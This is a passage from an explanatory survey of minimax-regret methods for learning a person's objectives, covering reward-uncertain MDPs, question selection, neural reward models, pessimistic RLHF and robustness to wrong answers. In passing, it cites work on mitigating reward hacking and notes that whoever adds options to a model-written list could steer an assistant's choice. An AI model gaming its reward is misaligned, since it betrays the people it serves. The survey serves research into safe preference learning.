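The subproblem is much harder because it multiplies two unknowns, the reward function and the rival's frequencies. Regan and Boutilier handle this with a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state, which turns the subproblem into a mixed-integer program. With only 10 states and 5 actions, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, policies that never randomise.

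#### Why the system can't work backwards

When the rewards are known, dynamic programming avoids this kind of search by working backwards from the last stage, choosing the best action at each stage given the value of what follows. Minimising max regret at each stage fails to extend this method to unknown rewards, because it lets the adversary change the reward function between stages.

Suppose the assistant must act twice, with only A and B available each time, and the person gets the sum of the two values. A can lose 6 and B can lose 10, so a stage-by-stage calculation leads the assistant to pick A twice, with a max regret of 12. A followed by B has a max regret of only 10, because it loses 6 if w is 0 and 10 if w is 1. But the stage-by-stage calculation gives it a regret of 6 + 10 = 16, by setting w to 0 for the first choice and to 1 for the second, even though w must be the same for both.

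*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that a version of dynamic programming gives the exact answer when the uncertainties in different states are independent. A weight such as w breaks that condition because it affects the reward in every state. The paper also proposes an intermediate method in which the adversary can change the parameters only every n steps.

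### Acting well with most of the reward unknown

To reduce regret, Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, which ask whether the reward for one action in one state is at least b. They adapt the current-solution strategy to choose the question. The system multiplies the gap between each reward's upper and lower bounds by how often the chosen policy or its witness collects that reward. It then asks about the reward with the largest product and sets b at the midpoint of the gap. For example, a reward with a gap of 10 that a policy collects 0.1 times can change the policy's value by at most 1, while a reward with a gap of 2 that it collects five times can change the value by up to 10.

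They tested this on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions (50 state-action pairs). Max regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. About 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, compared with 15.6% for the strategy of halving the largest gap. Gap-halving reduced uncertainty far more, but most of that reduction was not needed to choose a policy.

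In a larger test, the system had to allocate resources among servers. This task had 900 state-action pairs, and the system asked about an average of 106.5 of them, or about 12%. A system can thus act well with very little information about most of the reward function, because good policies rarely or never reach many of the states, and because many rewards would have to be very different to change which policy is best.

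In the random problems, the system found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions. Proving that the policy was good took more questions than finding it, as in Wang and Boutilier's auctions. A system that waits for the proof may have a near-optimal policy about halfway through the interview but be unable to verify it yet.

The gap between finding a good policy and proving that it is good also depends on what the person tells the system. Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, compared bound queries with advice about the best action in a particular state. They used random problems with 20 to 50 states, two thirds of which had unknown rewards. Over ten rounds, bound queries quickly reduced max regret, while advice did badly on that measure. Advice did better on true regret, soon bringing the policy close to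 what the simulated user wanted. A system that learned from such advice and stopped only when max regret was low could keep asking long after its policy was good.

They also tested advice that includes the outcome the person is hoping for. Suppose a driver wants to take road Y for its view of a canyon. If the driver tells the navigation system only "take Y", it may switch back to the shorter road X as soon as it can. If the driver also mentions the canyon, the system can stay on Y until the canyon and then switch. When users gave all their advice at once, adding the outcome helped considerably on random problems but made essentially no difference in a grid world, where the hoped-for outcome was just the next square. In the back-and-forth version, both kinds of advice worked about equally well, and fewer than ten pieces of advice given one at a time did better than an average of 17 pieces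 of action-only advice given all at once.

Learning only what the current task requires is efficient, but the results may be of little use for other tasks. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) aims for an accurate estimate of each stakeholder's objective, so that the objectives can be combined and reused as the available policies change. A small max regret over one set of policies doesn't show that the system has learned the objective accurately, and the bound generally doesn't hold for another set.

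### Keeping only the policies that could be best

Computing minimax regret for uncertain rewards is NP-hard, and in practice the mixed-integer subproblem scales poorly. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) replaces this subproblem with a simpler one based on nondominated policies. A policy is nondominated if it is the best one under at least one feasible reward function. The adversary always picks a rival policy that is best under the chosen reward function, so every rival must be nondominated.

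If the system has a list of the nondominated policies, it can solve a small linear program for each one to find the reward function that gives that policy the biggest advantage over the current choice. In the four-plan problem, only A and B are nondominated, so the assistant needs to check only those two to find C's max regret. The shortcut limits only the rivals, so the system can still choose a dominated plan such as C. On problems with 3 to 7 states, the shortcut took roughly a tenth of the time of the mixed-integer version.

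The system first has to find the nondominated policies. It starts with the best policy for an arbitrary reward function, then tries changing one action in one state. If some feasible reward function makes the changed policy better than every policy on the list, the system finds the best policy for that reward function and adds it. The list is complete once no single change produces such a policy.

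The length of the list depends mainly on how many separate numbers make up the reward function. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no features of the state, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average from about 3 policies to 11. Adding features had a much greater effect. These are averages for problems with 64 states, where each feature adds two reward parameters:

| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
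|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

It therefore helps if the designer can describe the reward with a few parameters. A later paper, *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, develops questions and algorithms for rewards that are sums of separate parts.

#### Stopping safely with an incomplete list

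A system can also work with part of the list. In problems with 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies were enough to calculate minimax regret to within 2%, in under 0.4 seconds. But an incomplete list makes regret look too small, which can make the assistant stop asking too early. If the assistant has found A but not B, A's regret against the list is 0, so the assistant would stop, although A's max regret is 6.

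To prevent this, the system needs the largest amount, ε, by which the best listed policy could fall short of the best policy overall. In the example, ε is 6, because B is worth 6 and A is worth nothing at w = 0. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, add ε to the calculated regret and stop only when the total is within the threshold. Their algorithm tracks ε by dividing the feasible set into regions according to which listed policy is best there. The shortfall is always largest at a corner of some region, so the system needs to check only the corners.

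The system also updates the list during the interview. Each answer shrinks the feasible set, so some policies are no longer best under any feasible reward function. The system can drop these and look for more relevant ones while it waits for the next answer.

The test case was a system that guides a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. At each step the system can wait, give a prompt at one of several levels of intrusiveness, or call a caregiver. It has to weigh finishing the task against delay and interrupting someone who might manage alone. The reward function has 12 unknown parameters, and a caregiver would answer the questions about it. The task has about 3,000 state-action pairs.

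With a fixed list containing less than 5% of the nondominated policies, the limit on regret stopped falling after roughly 40 questions, at about 18% of its starting level. When the system spent ten seconds updating the list between questions, it found a provably optimal policy after about 60. It also needed only about 12 questions to bring the limit down to 20%, compared with almost 35 for the fixed list. In this case poor computation, much like poor questions, made the system ask the caregiver for more answers than the decision required.

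Regan and Boutilier used bound queries for simplicity and suggested comparisons between trajectories (sequences of states and actions) as a future alternative. They noted that trajectories often contain details irrelevant to the reward, so summaries that count the relevant events might be easier to compare.

### Asking questions while working backwards

Asking questions can make dynamic programming usable again. In Weng and Zanuttini's *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2013), the system runs a standard dynamic-programming method and can ask a tutor to compare sequences of rewards. Benabbou and Perny's *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (2017) does something similar for decision trees, in which choices alternate with chance events.

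Their system works backward from the last decisions to the first. At each decision, it asks questions until the max regret among the remaining options is small enough, then keeps only one option. If the designer will accept a total loss of δ and no path through the tree contains more than n decisions, the limit at each decision is δ/n, so the losses along any path add up to at most δ.

This is safe even though the adversary can still change the objective between stages, because the sum of the stages' regrets may overstate the true total, as it did for A followed by B, but never understates it. The system keeps asking until that sum is acceptable. In the two-stage example, one answer to "A or B?" brings the regret of both stages to zero.

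Benabbou and Perny ask people standard gamble questions about single outcomes rather than comparisons of whole policies, since each policy is a complicated lottery over many outcomes. They prove that the number of questions and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the tree.

The backward method takes less computing time but needs more answers from the person. With simulated users and a tolerance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it solved trees with 12 levels in about 1.2 seconds with 20 questions. A system that listed every policy that could be best before asking any questions needed only about nine, but it took 12 minutes. On trees with 14 levels, that system was still running after five hours. The backward method solved trees with 18 levels, which have 2⁵¹¹ policies, in about a minute with 23 questions. For small trees, the slower method would be easier on the person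 because it asks fewer questions, but it takes too long on large ones.

### Showing people the robot paths that differ most

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) uses regret only to choose questions, whereas the systems described so far also use it to decide when to stop. A robot shows a person two paths and asks which is better. The cost of each path is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance to other vehicles, and the robot has to learn the weights.

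They define regret as a ratio instead of a difference. If the robot's path costs 12 under the person's true weights and the cheapest path costs 10, the regret is 12/10 = 1.2, and what they call the path error is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Doubling every cost leaves the ratio unchanged, which removes one of the scaling problems that affect ordinary regret. The ratio still depends on where the zero point is, so adding 100 to both costs would shrink the path error to about 0.02.

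To choose each question, the robot considers pairs of paths that are optimal under different sets of weights. It scores each pair by adding the regret of taking the first path when the second is optimal and the regret of taking the second when the first is optimal, then multiplying the sum by the posterior probabilities of both sets of weights. It shows the pair with the highest score. If we measure regret as a difference and give every set of weights the same probability, the best pair among the four plans is A and B, whose regrets add up to 6 + 10 = 16. This method would therefore ask "A or B?" first, while the current-solution strategy starts with "A or C?".

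Finding the best pair exactly is a hard non-convex problem, so Wilde and colleagues search a sample of weights and their optimal paths. They compared their method with the information-gain questions of Bıyık and colleagues in three simulated tasks, allowing ten questions each time:

- In a driving task with four features, the two methods ended with about the same path error, although information gain came closer to the true weights.
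- In a driving task with more features, information gain made little progress after the sixth question, and its median path error was still about 0.05 after the tenth. The regret method had a mean and median close to zero by the eighth.
- A mobile robot had to cross a building with 18 areas that a user might want it to use or avoid. The regret method found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. With information gain, the average path error was still about 0.15 after eight.

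In the mobile-robot task, both methods were equally bad at estimating the weights. As in Regan and Boutilier's experiments, the system could choose well without learning the reward function. The regret questions were also easier to answer in the first driving task, where simulated users picked the better path 94% of the time, compared with 84% for information gain. This makes sense, because two paths with high regret relative to each other usually differ a lot in cost.

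Wilde and colleagues also checked whether a good result in one situation predicts good results in others. In the first driving task, path error in training correlated at 0.92 with path error in new traffic situations, while error in the weights correlated at only 0.28. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted path error in new situations, because knowing how a person feels about the areas on one route is little help on a route through different areas.

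These comparisons support using regret to choose questions, at least when there are many features, but all the users were simulated. The method also doesn't guarantee any limit on the max regret of the path the robot finally takes. It stops after a set number of questions, and the robot takes the path that is optimal for the posterior mean of the weights.

### Neural reward models

All of these methods describe the reward with a manageable number of parameters and usually assume that it is linear in them. Some recent work, such as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), also uses a linear reward model, in this case to define the set of policies that could still be optimal. The paper gives conditions under which people need to compare trajectories from only two policies, a trusted reference policy and the best policy for the current reward function. Total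 regret during learning then stays within a constant factor of what the most informative pair would achieve.

The exact methods fail in several ways for the neural networks that developers use as reward models for language models. With a linear reward, each answer cuts the feasible set along a flat surface. The remaining set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, which a linear program can search. A network's output isn't linear in its parameters, so the parameters that fit the answers don't form a simple shape. A flexible network can also fit every answer and still give almost any score to a response unlike those people have compared. Unless the designer restricts the network, the worst case may remain very bad however many questions people answer.

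Another obstacle is the subproblem of finding the reward function and rival policy that maximize the current policy's regret. For a language model, finding a good policy for even one reward function requires reinforcement learning, which doesn't guarantee the best policy. No one can find the exact best policy for every reward network that fits the data.

Researchers estimate uncertainty from a sample of reward models. An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. Dropout switches off a random part of a single network for each prediction. The Laplace approximation places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from the posterior, but it takes so much computation that researchers often apply it only to the network's last layer.

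A developer with a short list of candidate responses can use such a sample to fill in a regret table like the one for the four plans. But the largest regret in that table is only a lower bound on max regret. Suppose five models estimate w as 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Plan A has zero regret under all of them but a regret of 6 for someone whose w is 0. This is the same problem as an incomplete list of policies, except that the developer has no ε to add.

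#### Tracking uncertainty in a smaller space

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık (2026) try to reduce the computation needed to maintain a posterior over networks. They rely on evidence that a network can often be trained to solve a task by adjusting far fewer numbers than it has parameters. They first train a network on eight comparisons, save its parameters many times during training, and use these snapshots to compute 200 main directions of change. They then keep a posterior only over positions along those directions and update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

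They tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, such as running, twirling a pen with a robot hand and navigating a maze. Each system got 60 further comparisons, with simulated answers that were wrong roughly 5% to 15% of the time. The new method predicted held-out comparisons as well as or better than the four alternatives. It was also much faster, taking about 12 minutes compared with 13 hours for last-layer MCMC.

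However, its carefully chosen questions did not clearly beat random ones. Zhou and Bıyık chose questions by information gain and scored each method by how quickly its predictions improved. The table shows how much each method gained over a version of itself that asked random questions:

| Method | Gain over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
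| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Subspace method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions rather than asking random ones clearly helped the ensemble, the Laplace approximation and last-layer MCMC. The subspace method scored only 0.01 higher with chosen questions than with random ones, but 0.05 higher than the ensemble when both used chosen questions. Getting more out of each answer therefore mattered more for this method than picking the right question. With two other popular ways of choosing questions, the subspace method did no better than with random ones.

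These scores measure how well a reward model predicts comparisons, which is different from regret. When Zhou and Bıyık trained policies on the learned reward models, the policies from all the methods performed about equally well, and either matched policies trained on the true rewards or did slightly worse. The differences in prediction therefore seem to have had little effect on the final decisions. This result also suggests that some of the systems could have stopped before question 60, but none of them had a rule for checking whether they could stop.

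The main tests used small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Bıyık say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of large language models. Careful question selection may also help less at that scale. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests such selection in a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons of its own responses. A modern model's responses already form a rich set of relevant candidates, so even a random pair may be a fairly good question.

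## Whether minimax regret is too cautious or not cautious enough

Some critics find minimax regret too cautious, because it gives an objective that hardly anyone has as much weight as one that nearly everyone has. Others think it isn't cautious enough, because it treats missing a gain as being just as bad as causing a loss of the same size. Both complaints arise because the rule considers only the size of a possible loss, not how likely it is or whether it leaves the person worse off than before.

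### One far-fetched objective

Suppose the assistant is almost certain that w lies between 0.5 and 1, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that w is 0. A is the best plan throughout that range, but the possibility that w is 0 keeps A's maximum regret at 6, so the assistant still takes C under minimax regret. If w is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, C is worth 2.5 less than A on average, so the assistant gives up about 2.5 to avoid an expected loss of 0.006.

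Here one truthful answer to "A or B?" would settle the matter, but a larger problem can contain many unlikely objectives that each need their own question. Suppose a plan has 20 side effects, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being the one thing the person can't stand. If the plan has a side effect they can't stand, they would lose 6 by getting the plan instead of a safe alternative. If they mind none of the side effects, they would lose 6 by getting the alternative. Each question covers one side effect.

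Both options have a max regret of 6 until the person has dismissed the last of the 20 side effects. Yet the plan's expected loss is only 0.12 at the start, and each question is worth 0.006. If asking a question reduces utility by 0.01, an assistant that compares that reduction with the question's value takes the plan immediately. Waiting for a small max regret would lose 0.2 by asking 20 questions, to prevent an expected loss of 0.12.

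### Ten questions instead of eighty

Boutilier and colleagues reply that good questions soon reduce max regret, and therefore expected loss under any prior, to nearly zero. In their car-rental problem, 80 questions brought max regret below 2%. Switching to expected value at that point could gain the user less than 2% on average, so the choice of rule hardly matters.

The degree of caution matters more in a short interview. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* puts a typical survey at about ten comparisons, because longer ones tire people. In its simulations, choosing each question to reduce worst-case regret brought that regret to 0.38 on a normalised scale, averaged over interviews of different lengths, compared with 0.58 for the best of five rival methods. This is a clear improvement, but a worst-case regret of 0.38 still allows a large loss.

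While the limit is high, it is little help in judging which option is better. Before any questions are asked, the limit on C's expected loss is 4. Under a uniform prior, C's expected loss is 2.125, almost twice A's.

### Acting when waiting is safe

The opposite charge is easiest to see with two options and two feasible objectives:

| Option | First objective | Second objective | Lowest value | Max regret |
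|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 100 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The system acts under minimax regret, because its largest possible regret is 60 if it acts and 100 if it waits. Under maximin it waits, because the worst outcome of waiting is 0 and the worst outcome of acting is −60. If the first objective has probability p, acting is worth 100p − 60(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.375. If p is 0.1, acting loses 44 on average, but the system still acts under minimax regret.

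Regret also doesn't distinguish a harm from a smaller benefit. If we add 1,000 to both values under the second objective, acting is worth 940 and waiting is worth 1,000. Acting is now a smaller benefit instead of a harm, but every regret in the table stays the same.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly complain in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that much theoretical work on AI risk compares a system with the best possible performance, which cannot distinguish disappointing results from damaging ones. They propose comparing it with a baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. To distinguish minor damage, such as a broken vase, from a catastrophe, they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The closer the system brings the outcome's value to that point, the more catastrophic its performance.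 In the example above, if waiting is the baseline, acting falls below it under the second objective, while waiting has a regret of 100 but does no damage.

A defender of minimax regret can answer that the values already account for how much the person cares about each outcome. If missing a gain of 100 is worse for them than losing 60, acting protects them from the larger loss, and a designer who thinks the harm is worse should have given it a lower value. This is reasonable when one person bears both outcomes and the two objectives share a trustworthy unit. But comparisons don't supply that unit. If every value under the first objective were halved, the regret from waiting would drop to 50, below the 60 from acting, and the system would wait.

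### Irreversible harm and the option to ask

If the loss of 60 is permanent and includes all later consequences, acting is no worse than the table shows. But the 0 for waiting is wrong, because a system that waits can still act later, when it knows more.

We can correct this by adding a third option, in which the system asks which objective is right and acts only if it is the first. Suppose asking reduces the value of either outcome by 5. Asking is then worth 95 under the first objective and −5 under the second, so its max regret is 5, and minimax regret now selects it. Asking also has the highest expected value when p is between 0.05 and about 0.92. Maximin still selects waiting, because asking could leave the person 5 worse off.

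Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give an example with a more expensive check. A robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls down the stairs and breaks either one of them or ten. The client will tolerate one broken cupcake but not ten:

| Action | One broken | Ten broken | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
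| Go back for new ones | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Open the box and check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

Checking is the minimax regret choice. It also has the highest expected value if the two cases are equally likely, but only by a margin of 1. If the probability of one broken cupcake rises to 0.51, continuing is best on average, and if it falls to 0.49, going back is best. A prior precise enough to choose between these actions would be hard to defend.

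Deferral thus removes the worst of the recklessness but brings back the excess caution. In the act-or-wait example, the maximum regret of asking equals the loss from asking, so the system would accept a loss of up to 60 to get an answer, even if p were 0.99 and the answer were worth only 0.6 on average. Deferral also helps only if delay loses little. If asking takes so long that the gain shrinks from 100 to 30, the regret from asking is 70, which is above that limit, so the system acts straight away.

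A hard limit on harm works in that case too. The designer could reject every option that might leave the person more than 10 below the baseline, then minimise max regret among the rest. The system would never risk the loss of 60. However, a hard limit ignores probability, as max regret does, so a single far-fetched objective could block an action that would help almost everyone. Losses within the limit would still count the same as missed gains. Despite these drawbacks, the limit seems justified for severe and permanent harm, while for ordinary mistakes the option to ask is probably enough.

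### What maximin gives up

In the four-plan problem, maximin picks D, minimax regret picks C, and expected value under a uniform prior picks A. Choosing D guarantees 3 but risks a regret of 7.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, describe the central objection to maximin, that it concentrates on the case with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. In their example, one option is worth 0 in a bad case and 20 in a good case, and another is worth 1 and 10. Minimax regret picks the first option, while maximin picks the second, which gains 1 in the bad case but gives up 10 in the good one.

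Maximin has another problem when the cases are different objectives, because its choice depends on where each objective's zero is. Suppose w can only be 0 or 1. Adding 10 to the value of every plan at w = 1 changes none of the person's preferences, but it switches maximin's choice from D to B. The minimax regret choice is still C. Using maximin in a system that learns only from comparisons is therefore unjustified unless we assume a zero point for each objective.

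Maximin can also leave a system with no reason to ask anything. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* proves that if the set of options is convex, meaning that any blend of two options is also an option, questions bring no benefit in the worst case. With the four plans, for example, a blend of 3/8 A and 5/8 B is worth 3.75 at every weight. If the assistant asks "A or B?", w could still be 0.375 after either answer, and no option is worth more than 3.75 at that weight. The question therefore cannot raise the guaranteed value, even though it would reduce minimax regret to zero. Without blends, the same question raises the guaranteed value from 3 to 3.75.

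For separate options, evaluating a set of questions is NP-hard under both rules, even when the system has only two options to recommend. Regret takes more computation in practice, so the researchers tested it on smaller problems. They also compared the two rules on one simulated dataset, with a time limit of an hour:

| Questions chosen for | Worst-case value (higher is better) | Worst-case regret (lower is better) |
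|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Each set of questions did better on the measure it was chosen for, so a designer should settle on the rule for the final choice before choosing the questions. The differences were modest, though, and asking good questions mattered much more than which rule was used. With maximin and questions chosen one at a time, the average guaranteed value after ten questions was 0.94, compared with 0.70 for random questions. Most of the gain came in the first four or five questions.

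### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Caution is easier to defend when a system must learn from an existing set of comparisons and cannot ask for more. The usual greedy approach fits the reward function that best explains the comparisons, then takes whatever scores highest. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study rewards that are linear in known features. They prove that however many comparisons there are, in some problems the greedy policy falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average.

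Their alternative is pessimistic. It keeps every reward function within the margin of error of the fitted one, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them, and takes the policy with the highest score. With d features and n comparisons, its shortfall is, with probability 1 − δ, at most proportional to

√((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the limit. The result requires adequate coverage, roughly meaning that the comparisons contain enough information about a good policy.

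The greedy policy fails because estimates for rarely tested options are unreliable, and the highest estimate is often too high by chance. Suppose the data show that response X is worth between 1.9 and 2.1, but annotators rarely saw response Y, so its value could be anywhere from −1 to 7. A greedy system compares the midpoints, 2 and 3, and takes Y, while a pessimistic system compares the lower bounds, 1.9 and −1, and takes X.

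Minimax regret makes the same choice as the greedy system. X's maximum regret is 7 − 1.9 = 5.1 and Y's is 2.1 − (−1) = 3.1, so the rule picks Y. When the values of two options can vary independently, minimax regret always picks the option whose range has the higher midpoint. This strongly supports the charge that the rule is not cautious enough, at least for systems that must choose among many poorly tested options. If the system could still ask questions, it should ask about Y before choosing it.

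#### Pessimistic compared with what?

Because comparisons leave the zero point open, a pessimistic system needs a reference option. It looks for the option x whose advantage over the reference y is largest in the worst case:

maximise over x: the minimum over u in U of u(x) − u(y)

This is the same as minimising the pairwise max regret, PMR(x, y). With D as the reference and w anywhere from 0 to 1, the worst-case advantages are −3 for A, −3 for B and −1 for C, so the assistant stays with D. With A as the reference, they are −10 for B, −4 for C and −7 for D, so it stays with A. An available reference option scores 0 against itself, so the assistant leaves it only for an option that is better under every feasible objective.

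The safety of pessimism thus depends on its reference. Everyone gets at least 3 if the reference is D, but a person with w = 0 gets nothing if it is A. Minimax regret avoids having to choose a reference by treating every available option as a possible one and minimising the largest shortfall.

For language models, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty used in standard RLHF can provide the pessimism. The reference would then be the model developers started with, so that model's quality would determine how much protection the penalty offers.

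Economists who design public programmes face the same choice of reference. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use two worst-case criteria, one for people's welfare under a policy and one for the improvement the policy brings. Their uncertainty is about what a programme does rather than what people want, but their results show that guarding against the worst case does not always mean doing less. In data on Head Start, an early-childhood programme for poor families, the standard method assigned no children to the programme, while the robust method gave priority to children from families with lower incomes and less-educated mothers.

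### A plan that nobody takes

If plan B is removed from the list, A's max regret falls to 3, because the best alternative at w = 0 is then D. C's is still 4 and D's is still 7, so the assistant chooses A. With B on the list, A's max regret is 6 and the assistant chooses C. The choice between A and C therefore depends on whether B is available, even though the assistant doesn't choose B in either case.

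Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared decision rules by the conditions, or axioms, that they satisfy. Three of these conditions show where the rules differ:

| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option doesn't change the order of the others | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding a constant to every option's value under one objective changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
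| Listing the same objective twice changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No |

The first condition is called row adjunction or independence of irrelevant alternatives. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call the second one bonus invariance, because a bonus that arrives whatever you do should not affect your choice. The third matters for anyone who averages over a list of reward models, since nine near-copies of one model will outweigh a single different one. No rule meets all three conditions and Milnor's more basic requirements, so a designer has to give up at least one of them.

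Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker form of the first condition. In this form, a new option can change the order of the others only if it is better than all of them under some feasible objective. Adding D, which is never the best plan, therefore leaves the order of A, B and C unchanged, as does adding a copy of one of them. Puppe and Schlag show that, given their other axioms, minimax regret is the only rule that combines this weaker condition with a version of bonus invariance.

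A second defence is that B is relevant to the choice. If B is available, a person with w = 0 could have had 6, so giving them A means a loss of 6 instead of 3. A rule based on losses should depend on that difference. The effect also disappears as the assistant learns more. Once it knows w is above 0.375, it takes A whether or not B is available. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, even treats this sensitivity to other options as a sign that the decision maker cannot settle on probabilities.

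The defences are weaker if B was available yesterday but isn't today. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) points out that it is unclear whether such forgone options should count. The assistant takes C if B counts and A if it doesn't. Halpern and Leung find that counting forgone options can explain some common patterns in human behaviour, and they identify when doing so guarantees a form of consistency over time.

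The problem is more serious when a language model writes the list of options. The choice between A and C then depends on whether the model happens to suggest B, and so does the point at which the assistant stops asking. With a threshold of 3.5, the assistant would take A immediately if B were missing, but would have to ask a question if B were listed. If the model invented B and nobody could carry it out, the assistant would be protecting the person from missing something they could never have had. Anyone who can add options to the list could also steer the choice, even if their own options were never chosen.

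It is sensible to check that each option is possible before counting it towards regret, and to fix the list of options before the first question. The designer can also generate several lists and see whether the choice changes. These precautions matter less for expected value, which under a uniform prior favours A over C, at 5 to 4, whether or not B is on the list.

### Rules in between

A designer who has some idea of the probabilities, but doesn't trust any single prior, can use a set of priors. Halpern and Leung describe a rule that calculates each option's expected regret under every prior in the set and picks the option whose highest expected regret is lowest. The rule is the same as minimax regret if the set contains every possible prior, and the same as maximising expected value if it contains only one.

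In the act-or-wait example, suppose p is between 0.2 and 0.4. The expected regret of acting is at most 0.8 × 60 = 48, and that of waiting is at most 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the system waits. The rule also keeps the choice in the cupcake example from depending on a tiny difference. If the probability of one broken cupcake is between 0.49 and 0.51, the maximum expected regret is 5,100 for both continuing and going back, and 4,999 for checking, so the robot checks.

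Halpern and Leung go further. They give each prior a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how seriously to take it, and multiply its expected regret by that weight. After each observation, they multiply each weight by the probability its prior gave that observation, then rescale so that the largest weight is 1. If the observations come from a stable source, the weights gradually concentrate on one prior and the rule approaches maximizing expected value.

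We can apply this to the four plans by treating each w as a prior that is certain of that w. At first every weight is 1, and the assistant takes C with a max regret of 4. Suppose the person then picks A over B, answering according to the Bradley–Terry model. No answer rules out any w under that model, so unweighted minimax regret would still be 4. But this answer is very unlikely at the values of w where A does very badly, so A's highest weighted regret falls from 6 to about 0.28, and the assistant can take A. However, 0.28 no longer limits what the person can lose. Someone with w = 0 who picked A by mistake would still lose 6.

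Another approach is to use one posterior but pay extra attention to its bad end. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), Brown, Niekum and Petrik do this for systems that learn from demonstrations. They maximise

λ × (mean value) + (1 − λ) × (mean value in the worst cases)

where the worst cases are a set fraction of the posterior, such as 10%. The designer chooses λ, from 0 for full caution to 1 for expected value. With a uniform prior on w and the worst 10% of cases, the four plans give:

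| Plan | Mean value | Mean in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 4 | 2.2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

The assistant takes D if λ is below 0.44, C if it is between 0.44 and 0.63, and A if it is above 0.63. Unlikely objectives still count, but only in proportion to their share of the worst cases. In the act-or-wait example, if the second objective has a probability of 1%, it makes up a tenth of the worst 10% of cases. Those cases then average 84, and the system acts whatever λ is. If the probability is 10%, the worst cases average −60, and the system acts only if λ is above 0.42.

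The designer can apply the same blend to regret instead of value. The assistant then takes C if λ is below about 0.58 and A if λ is higher. It never takes D, because D has higher regret than C both on average and in the worst cases.

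## Whether the guarantee survives wrong answers

The minimax regret guarantee holds only while the person's objective is in the feasible set, and one wrong answer can exclude that objective. Suppose someone with w = 0 misreads the question and picks A over B. The assistant keeps only the weights above 0.375, where A is always the best plan, so it calculates a max regret of 0 and takes A. A is worth 0 to this person, while B would have been worth 6. A mistaken "B over A" also gives a calculated max regret of 0, but the actual regret can be up to 10, because someone with w = 1 gets B, worth 0, instead of A, worth 10.

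If a wrong answer rules out a person's true weights, further questions cannot restore them, because later answers only remove more weights. Adam and Destercke, in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, give the example of a person choosing a sandwich who puts 90% of the weight on flavour and 10% on price. Duck is worth 9 to them and fish 7.6, but they say they prefer fish. The system then rules out every weight on flavour above two thirds, including the true one.

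### Contradictory answers

Some mistakes are detectable because they contradict other answers. If the person picks A over C, w must be above 1/3, but if they then pick D over A, w must be below 0.3. No weight fits both answers, so the feasible set is empty and regret can't be calculated.

The system can then detect that something is wrong, but not which answer is at fault. Benabbou and colleagues describe an earlier search method, NEMO-II, that drops the oldest answers until some objective fits the rest. This is sensible if people work out what they want as they answer. But if the latest answer is wrong, the method discards a correct answer and keeps the wrong one. Here it would drop "A over C", keep the weights below 0.3 and lead the assistant to B.

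The current-solution strategy never produces an empty feasible set, which would at least warn the designer that an answer was wrong. A designer who wants to catch mistakes has to use some questions as checks. For example, after the answer "A over B", the assistant could ask "A or D?". An answer of "A" would not narrow the feasible set, but an answer of "D" would show that at least one of the two answers was wrong.

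### Why a noise model alone is not enough

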